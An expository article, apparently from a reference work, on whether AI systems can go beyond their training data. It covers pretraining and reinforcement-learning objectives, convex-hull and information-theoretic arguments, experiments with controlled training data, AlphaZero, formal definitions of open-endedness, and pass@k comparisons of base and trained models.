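# Whether AI systems can go beyond their training data, and open-endedness research at AI laboratories

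## What it means for an AI system to go beyond its training data

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Engineers build one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts a very large body of human writing well, and people then use it to produce new text. Researchers disagree about whether such a model, or a larger system that includes one, can arrive at ideas and abilities that the original writing did not contain. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the meaning of "new", which can describe anything from an unfamiliar sentence to a new branch of chemistry. Researchers in the related field of open-endedness study how to build a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point, as biological evolution has done for billions of years.

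### Training a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text $x$ is the product of these, as Franceschelli and Musolesi set out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

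Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. To write, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives passages from the collection, and after each one a training algorithm nudges the parameters so that the tokens which really came next become more probable. The quantity that this procedure reduces is the cross-entropy loss,

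$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the training distribution, the probability distribution from which one treats the training examples as draws. The loss is smallest when $p_\theta$ equals $p$. Suppose that after certain opening words the training text continues with "tea" half of the time and "coffee" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 does better whenever "tea" comes up, but it loses 3.3 bits on every "coffee", and its average is 1.7 bits. Any departure from the true proportions costs something, so training pulls the model's outputs towards the proportions in the data.

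Statisticians have long called this task density estimation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a program that only recites random training documents fails at it, because it gives zero probability to every other sentence, including ordinary ones from the same source. Pretraining therefore aims to go beyond the training data, but not beyond the distribution they came from. Models can fit that distribution closely. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models continue real conversations and compared the results with what people had written, on a scale where 1 means statistically indistinguishable. Base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training, scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations.

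Versions of the same models with further training as assistants scored substantially lower. That further training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give the usual objective for tasks with checkable answers:

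$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y}[R(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q\big)\Big]$$

The reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer $y$ to a problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the base model, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The second term, which some methods leave out, penalises $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the two models' probabilities for answers to $x$ differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Even without the penalty, training is still tied to the original data, because the algorithm can only reward answers that the model generates.

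### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. An input or output is out of distribution if it is very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution. A small example shows how these ideas differ from the geometric ones that people often use instead.

A point can belong to the support of a data source and still be absent from the training data. For example, a source might emit (1, 1) with probability 0.6, (2, 2) with probability 0.399 and (4, 4) with probability 0.001. Its support is those three points, but a sample of 1,000 pairs will not include (4, 4) about 37 percent of the time.

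Suppose a data set contains all three pairs and the task is to make a prediction at (3, 3). That pair is out of distribution because the source never emits it, but it lies halfway between (2, 2) and (4, 4). The convex hull of the data is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with no negative weights. On the standard definition, which Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) state in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, a prediction inside the hull is interpolation and a prediction anywhere else is extrapolation. A prediction at (3, 3) is therefore interpolation, while one at (6, 6), which is on the same line but past the data, is extrapolation.

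The point (3, 5) is not on the line, and the standard definition counts reaching it as extrapolation too. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) calls this hyperpolation instead, because no weighting of the data points reaches (3, 5), even when some weights are negative. Hyperpolation is sometimes possible. In Ord's example, a person who sees a hyperbola of lamplight on a wall can work out the whole cone of light in the room, because the cone is a simpler object than the hyperbola, which is a slice of it.

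Text is harder to place because it must first be converted into lists of numbers, and which texts lie "between" others depends on the conversion method. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) nevertheless claims that language models can only interpolate within the hull of their training data. Experiments with known training data can test this claim.

A model's support differs from the support of its data. The model's last step, a function called softmax, gives every token some probability, so every finite text could in principle appear, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Wu and colleagues observe that many correct answers are so improbable that nobody will ever see them. If one attempt succeeds with probability $s$, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is $1-(1-s)^k$. If $s$ is one in a million, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 0.1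 percent. In practice, the probability of a good answer therefore matters much more than whether the model could produce it at all.

### Four senses of novelty

In the least demanding sense, an AI system goes beyond its training data when it produces a novel output, meaning a text, image or program that does not occur in that data. Models do this constantly, and many of the outputs are worthless. An invented birthday, for example, is a novel output but not a discovery. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training distribution well will generate falsehoods even if every training sentence is true. For arbitrary facts, they expect an error rate at least about as high as the share of facts that occur only once in the data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

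A more specific sense of going beyond the training data is combining known parts in a new way. For example, if a model has seen limericks and tax treaties but never a limerick about a tax treaty, asking it to write one tests whether it can combine the two. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) likens this ability to compositional generalisation, language researchers' term for handling new arrangements of familiar elements.

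A novel capability is a property of a model or system, not of any single text. A model or system has one when it succeeds at a kind of task that the earlier model failed at in any realistic number of attempts. The definition therefore depends on how many attempts count as realistic. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in two, someone who gave the earlier model a thousand attempts would probably have seen it fail every time and would call the capability new. Ten million attempts would probably have shown that the earlier model could sometimes do the task, and that training only made it reliable.

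The most demanding sense is a new concept or problem, one that changes what people are able to ask.

These senses overlap with cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's well-known account of human creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and describes three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, and finds things there that nobody had noticed. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings,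 until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring and opened up the field of aromatic chemistry. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the three kinds as search operations, in which combination changes where the parts come from, exploration changes the candidate solution, and transformation changes the rules that decide which candidates are admissible.

The four senses only partly match Boden's types of creativity. Novel combinations correspond to combinational creativity, and new concepts mostly to transformational creativity. A novel output counts as exploratory creativity if it has some value and keeps to an existing style. The invented birthday fits none of the types, because Boden requires value. Novel capability has no counterpart, because Boden classifies ideas by how they arise and does not compare what someone could do before and after. Boden also distinguishes ideas that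 are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. She concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before.

Franceschelli and Musolesi apply this scheme to AI agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop, carry out the actions it writes and feed the results back in. They accept that agents achieve combination and exploration but deny that they achieve transformation, because every step, even the invention of a new tool, is a sample from a probabilistic model of human language and so stays within what people have already thought. That inference seems too quick, because a process that generates candidates by simple means can end up far from its starting point if something outside it keeps selecting the good ones. Ord's example is biological evolution.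 Mutation changes genes at random, the environment tests each resulting organism, and over three billion years this led from single cells to eyes and brains.

### Fixed models and systems that gather data

Whether an AI system can go beyond its training data depends largely on whether one is assessing a fixed model or a larger system that includes it. A fixed model's parameters no longer change, and its outputs depend on its training, the prompt and chance. A larger system may also search, run experiments or play against itself, and then learn from the results. These results become new training data, which can contain facts that nobody had collected before.

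AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clean case because it began with no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position the network outputs a set of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move, the program uses both to guide a search through possible continuations, and the search returns better move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays both sides in this way to the end of the game, where the rules give the true result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

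$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

which moves the estimate towards the result and the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, while the last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term is a cross-entropy, as in pretraining, except that the target comes from the program's own search and not from human writing.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human expertise, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. Separately trained copies beat the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, and an earlier DeepMind program for Go. During training, AlphaZero also found the twelve most common human chess openings, which in Boden's terms were new to the program but not new in history.

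AlphaZero still learns from a training distribution, but that distribution changes as stronger networks play better games, which train the next version. The rules add new information because they determine who won, regardless of what the network predicted. But few fields have an evaluator that is so exact and takes so little compute to run, and AlphaZero explored chess without changing the game. Its skill also did not carry over between games, as a network trained on chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

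### The formal definition of open-endedness

A process that builds on its own results may keep producing new things indefinitely, or it may stop. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, call evolution on Earth a "never-ending algorithm" and contrast it with computer programs modelled on it, which soon run out of new things to find. They also doubt that anyone can measure open-endedness fully objectively. For instance, bicycle gears count as an innovation only where there are hills that somebody wants to climb.

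Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, deal with the difficulty by writing an observer into the definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which might be designs, game strategies or scientific papers. The observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and uses them to predict a later artifact $X_T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions. The condition of novelty is

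$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: stop the observer's education at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still less predictable one will come after it. The condition of learnability is

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here the artifact stays the same and the history grows, and the longer history must make the artifact easier to predict.

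Random noise fails on novelty because later outputs are no harder to predict than earlier ones. An observer who knows that a coin is fair expects an error of 1 bit on the next toss, and also on the toss a million places later. A repeating process fails on novelty too. Once an observer has watched a traffic light go through its cycle, the expected error on every later colour is zero. Hughes and colleagues illustrate a failure of learnability with a television that shows random noise and occasionally jumps to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each jump is a surprise, and the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

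Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would find nothing new in it. Someone who reads ever more difficult encyclopedia articles will find the series open-ended until they start to forget the earlier ones, at which point a longer history no longer helps. The observer also decides what counts as interesting by choosing which errors to measure. Meeting the two conditions does not guarantee that a system is thorough. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that amateurs can learn.

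Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and they conclude that a model trained on a fixed data set is not open-ended, at least to an observer who can model that data set. Such an observer can learn any regularity the model could learn, after which the model's outputs stop getting harder to predict. No human comes close to being able to do this, so a fixed model could still surprise people for a long time. The argument is also weaker when a model can receive new information. Developers retrain models on fresh data, and prompts can include outside results, so a model might keep recombining concepts productively if an external test of validity separates the good results from the bad.

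## Experiments on models whose training data is known

When a leading language model produces something surprising, outsiders can rarely check whether it was in the training data, because companies seldom publish that data and nobody could read all of it. One way around this is to argue from how training works to what any such model could do. Another is to train smaller models on data the researchers chose themselves, so that they know exactly what is new.

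### The convex hull argument

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* sets out the argument for a structural limit in full. It has four steps:

1. Training fits a model to the statistical patterns in a fixed collection of text, which stops at some date.
2. Everything the model generates is a recombination of those patterns or an interpolation between them.
3. Interpolation cannot leave the convex hull of the training data.
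4. A model therefore cannot reliably do a task whose answer lies outside the hull.

According to the paper, models also can't do tasks that need causal reasoning which the correlations in the text do not capture, or tasks that depend on events after the cutoff date. On this view, larger models and better prompts don't help, and more data only moves the boundary. The paper predicts that errors will grow gradually as a task approaches the edge of the data, and that performance will collapse once the task is past it.

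The paper's own test concerns a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. A model of the GPT-5.2 class had to write a program to generate realistic measurements. In the real experiment, the voltage and current sensors have independent noise, so the readings never fit Ohm's law exactly, and the typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms. In the model's data it was about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, which is rounding error, because the program had calculated one of the two readings from the other. A second attempt, with the full laboratory procedure in the prompt, kept every reading below the 0.3 volts at which the diodes start to have an effect.

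These mistakes are real, but they are weak evidence about a hull. A student who forgot to simulate sensor noise would make the first one, and an extra line of code would fix it. The paper also gives only a verbal argument that the experiment lies outside the hull. The argument is that no weighted combination of texts about resistors, diodes and noise could reproduce the measurements, but the paper doesn't define what it means to average texts.

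Step 4 has a bigger problem, which is that almost everything lies outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about $N$ points drawn at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of the others if $N$ is above

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost certainly falls outside if $N$ is below it. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal representations that a trained image classifier computes, kept 30 of their 512 dimensions, and found that only 1 percent of test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. Image classifiers nevertheless do well on new photographs. If nothing outside the hull were reachable, they would fail at almost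 all of them.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the relevant hull is in a space with fewer dimensions. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) gives some support for this. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer to the few dimensions it used, most test examples were inside the hull of the training examples. But he also found that being inside the hull did not seem to be what mattered.

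Whether a point lies inside the hull of the training data depends on the coordinates. Suppose the training data are four points on a circle, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A new point at 45 degrees lies outside the square that the four points form, so in ordinary coordinates a prediction there is extrapolation. If each point is described by its angle instead, 45 lies between 0 and 90, and the same prediction is interpolation. A neural network computes its own coordinates during training, so we cannot infer much about what it can do from the hull of the raw data.

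### Whether processing can add information

A more careful version of the argument drops the geometry. Let $W$ stand for some facts about the world, $D$ for the training data and $Y$ for what the model writes. If $Y$ depends on the world only through $D$, then a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This holds for a model of any size. If the training data reveal nothing about the height of a certain hill, no amount of processing will recover it, and the model can only be right by luck.

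The inequality is correct, but mutual information ignores how much computation is needed to work something out. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, so by this measure someone who knows the product learns nothing from being told the primes. In practice that person learns a great deal, because nobody knows how to find the primes with an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The rules of chess also determine the best move in every position, so by the same measure AlphaZero's games against itself added no information about chess, yet they took it from beginner to champion level. For an observer with limited computing power, working out the consequences of known facts can be as informative as a new observation.

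The inequality rules out only some kinds of discovery. A model trained on the axioms of mathematics could in principle find a proof that nobody has written down, because the axioms determine which theorems follow from them. Old medical papers, however, do not determine the result of next year's drug trial. Most of science is in between, because existing data often narrow the possibilities without settling the question.

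The inequality also has a condition, that the model's output depends on the world only through the training data. A program that looks something up or runs an experiment breaks that condition, and even a single yes-or-no test can add up to one bit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, build their reply on this. They agree that there is a ceiling on what a model can do through its parameters alone. Some inputs stay above it however one adjusts the parameters, either because the right answer needs information that neither the model nor the data available for the adjustment contains, or because it needs more exact computation than any achievable network can carry out. Write $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon$ for the inputs that some achievable setting of the parameters handles with an expected error of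 at most $\varepsilon$, and $\mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}_\varepsilon$ for those that become manageable with tools, documents or human help. An agent can then reach

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{ag}}_\varepsilon = \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon \cup \mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}_\varepsilon$$

which is larger than $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon$ whenever the tools supply something that the parameters cannot. Wang and colleagues call this result tautological themselves. What matters is how much the tools add, and they don't measure that. They also concede that agents fail in new ways, since a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over many steps. Their claim about exact computation is less secure than the one about missing information, because it rests partly on the past failures of particular networks at long arithmetic.

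*The Novelty Horizon* partly agrees with this. It accepts that a model connected to a physics simulator could get past the limit, but says the result would no longer be a pure language model. The remaining disagreement is about what a fixed model can do without help, which experiments can test directly.

### Unfamiliar functions and unfamiliar steps

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on numbers instead of words. Each training sequence listed inputs to a hidden function, each followed by its output: $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on. To predict the next output, the network had to infer the function from the pairs before it. The function changed from one sequence to the next, and the researchers tested whether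 the network could infer a function it had never seen. The main network had 9.5 million parameters and trained on about a billion sequences.

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves, and it could fit new examples of either. They then gave it weighted averages of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. The line and the wave could each have appeared in training, so their weighted average lies inside the convex hull in the space of functions, where, under the hull argument, accuracy should decline gradually at worst.

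The network did better on unusual members of a function family it had trained on. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled uncommon frequencies well but failed as they became extremely rare. In both experiments, it succeeded when the new function was close to functions that the training data covered well. It is unclear whether this carries over to language models. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat the work with numbers converted to tokens, as a language model would receive them, but that network barely learned the task.

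*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to language to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The models learned to transform short strings of letters with two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the final one.

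The models got everything right on the pairs of operations they had trained on. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on only three of the four possible pairs, the models got the fourth right 0.01 percent of the time. They got none right when the test also involved an operation missing from training.

The pattern of errors helps explain the failure. When the held-back pair was two rotations, which turn APPLE, for example, into NCCYR and then back into APPLE, the models always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always got the answer wrong. According to Zhao and colleagues, they were following the most similar pair from training, a rotation and then a shift, which would give CCYRN. When the models had trained only on rotate-then-shift and were tested on shift-then-rotate, their intermediate strings were always wrong but their answers were always right, because the order does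 not affect the result. A model's answer can therefore be wrong when its written reasoning looks sound, or right when the reasoning does not match the problem.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why models fail when the test differs from training. If the loss on any example is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

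Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss. It guarantees good results when the distributions are close, but it does not imply bad results when they are far apart. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the bound is at least $B$, which the loss can never exceed anyway. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that generalises perfectly to a completely different distribution, so the case for a limit depends on the experiments.

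The experiments are well controlled, but the main ones are very narrow. A model that sees only three pairs of operations can do perfectly in training by learning three separate procedures, so it has no need to learn what "do this, then that" means in general. People combine ideas in far more than three ways when they write. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly overcame the failure when examples of the missing kind were added, making up about 0.015 percent of the data. This could mean that the models lacked the ability until somebody put it in the data, or that they already had nearly all of it. I lean towards the second reading, because so few examples could hardly have taught both operations from nothing.

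In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) gave their models many more parts to combine and no single right answer. They built an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links and trained models on individual links. They then asked the models for a path between two distant concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. A path scored for novelty if it was long or used rare labels. It scored for utility if it met the requirements, and scored higher when there were more requirements. The creativity score multiplied the two, so an original path that didn't meet the requirements scored zero.

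Scores improved as Schapiro and colleagues increased the models from 1 million to 100 million parameters and trained them for longer. At 100 million parameters, networks with about 8 layers did best, while those with 2 to 4 layers or with 12 or more did clearly worse. The smaller models failed mostly by inventing concepts or links that did not exist. At the largest size, that error was much rarer and about as common as paths that were invalid for other reasons.

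At every model size, paths still tended to be less novel the more requirements they had to meet. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may explain why language models propose research ideas that sound original but turn out to be impractical. That is a large extrapolation from an artificial network of concepts and models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. The improvement with size is also evidence that models can learn to combine facts that appeared separately in training, which the letter experiments alone might lead one to doubt.

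### Playing better than the players in the data

A model's output can also be better than its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games from Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the result, never a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained each model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, with higher ratings meaning stronger players. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500.

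The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose three judges decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, more often than any single judge. With eleven judges, it is right about 75 percent of the time. The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all copy the same source, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

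A language model holds something like this vote when it picks its next move. Suppose that in some position 60 percent of players find the good move and 40 percent make the same blunder. Training pulls the model towards those proportions, so if it samples from them directly it will blunder 40 percent of the time. Most systems have a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which changes the probabilities before sampling:

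$$p_\tau(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\tau}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, a 60 to 40 split between two moves becomes about 98 to 2, and at 0.001, the lowest value Zhang and colleagues used, the model plays the most popular move almost every time. They prove that in an idealised setting a model sampling at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player in its data, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores.

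The gain came mainly from a small number of positions, where avoiding a blunder made a large difference. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' choices were less varied, and they measured less variety in that data. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The stronger players tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so a vote cannot correct them.

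Zhang and colleagues call the effect denoising and say it is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of a human expert. That seems right, since the model wins by playing moves that many weak players would have chosen. It is still a counterexample to the hull argument, because lowering the temperature is enough to move the model outside the players' convex hull. In the idealised setting, no fixed weighted average of the players can score higher than the best of them, so a model that beats them all must lie outside the hull.

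### Discoveries after a cutoff date

Chess has a known standard of good play, but a scientific discovery has to be something people did not know when the model was trained. One way to test whether a model can make one is to train it only on what people knew by a certain date, then ask it for something they discovered later.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, did this with crystal materials. Their theory starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of an unrecorded species is about 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues used the same idea to predict how often models state falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries must also be statements that the data do not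 contain. A model that puts more probability on unseen statements should therefore produce more discoveries and more errors. If a fraction $\gamma$ of its plausible new statements are true, it makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for each error. For example, if one in five is true, it makes one discovery for every four errors.

The researchers took training examples from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and test materials that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The text used in the models' original training predated both copies. Each prompt gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed, and the model had to produce the exact formula. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, while keeping the total number of examples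 the same.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3 percent of the test materials when its training data included no such examples, and for 27.8 percent when every example was of this kind. The same trend appeared in a second model and in a separate task about editing DNA. The effect persisted when the researchers fixed the number of different element combinations, so variety alone does not explain it. It disappeared when they trained on the same examples three or five times. As the theory predicts, false formulas also became more common, at least for unseen materials from the same period as the training data.

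About 72 percent of the test materials used combinations of elements that were absent from these training examples, so the models were doing more than filling gaps in familiar families. But the task was easier than this suggests, because the prompt listed the elements and left mainly their proportions to work out. Given only the elements, the model still succeeded for 13.9 percent of the materials. The researchers also controlled only the last stage of training, so the models may already have seen some compounds in papers published before the database added them. The original models assigned lower probabilities to the test materials than to the training materials, which is evidence against simple recall but doesn't rule it out. The improvement of 6.5 percentage points is good evidence that the make-up of the data matters, but the overall success rate is weaker evidence of discovery.

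Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a far harder test of the same type, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The information argument does not rule this out. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. A model could check a new theory against that figure without later data.

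If a model trained only on text from before general relativity produced the theory, the result would be impressive, but people might still disagree about what kind of novelty it showed. The theory combined ideas that were already in print, but it also introduced a major new concept by replacing the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. The experimenters would have to keep later editions and wrongly dated scans out of the training data, and write prompts that did not hint at the answer they already knew. Failure would be even harder to interpret. Researchers have trained small models entirely on old text, but a small model trained on modern text would not be expected to produce a new theory of gravity either. A small model's failure could therefore reflect its size or the amount of surviving text as easily as any limit on going beyond the training data.

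## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens them

A model learns from human-written text in pretraining and from its own attempts in reinforcement learning. AlphaZero used reinforcement learning to go from random moves to beating a champion chess program. Language models that practise on mathematics problems this way also improve a great deal, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the training only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, while others think it can also teach a model new abilities.

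### Learning from answers that a program can check

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program gives each of the model's answers a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on tests. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so developers can train on very many attempts.

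In a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, then gets an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

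If all 8 answers fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice the program adds a small constant to the denominator, which would otherwise also be zero.) The problem then contributes nothing to the update, however close the answers were to being right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach, even though it most needs to learn from them.

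This barrier is higher when the success rate is lower. With groups of 16 answers, a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 15 percent of groups. At a success rate of one in a million, a correct answer appears in about one in 62,500 groups. The barrier isn't absolute, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so progress on an easy problem can make it more likely to solve a harder one.

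### Counting what a model can reach

To find out whether training added an ability, researchers usually compare pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, before and after. Drawing exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy result. They therefore draw a larger number $n$ for each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

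averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 4 answers of which 1 is correct, for example, 3 of the 6 possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 25 percent into $1-(1-s)^k$ would give 0.44, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the success rate is one in a thousand, the chance falls to 23 percent. At one in a million it is about 0.03 percent, so a test with 256 attempts will nearly always count the problem as unsolved, even though the model can solve it.

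### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

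Longer training made the difference larger. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, success on single attempts at the test problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent over 450 steps, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. The base version of a similar model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, in up to 1,024 attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved.

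There are exceptions, such as the results on MATH500, an easier test. At 256 attempts, models trained with all six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly higher than the base model, at 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. With longer training, one of the six fell to 95.4 percent, below the base model.

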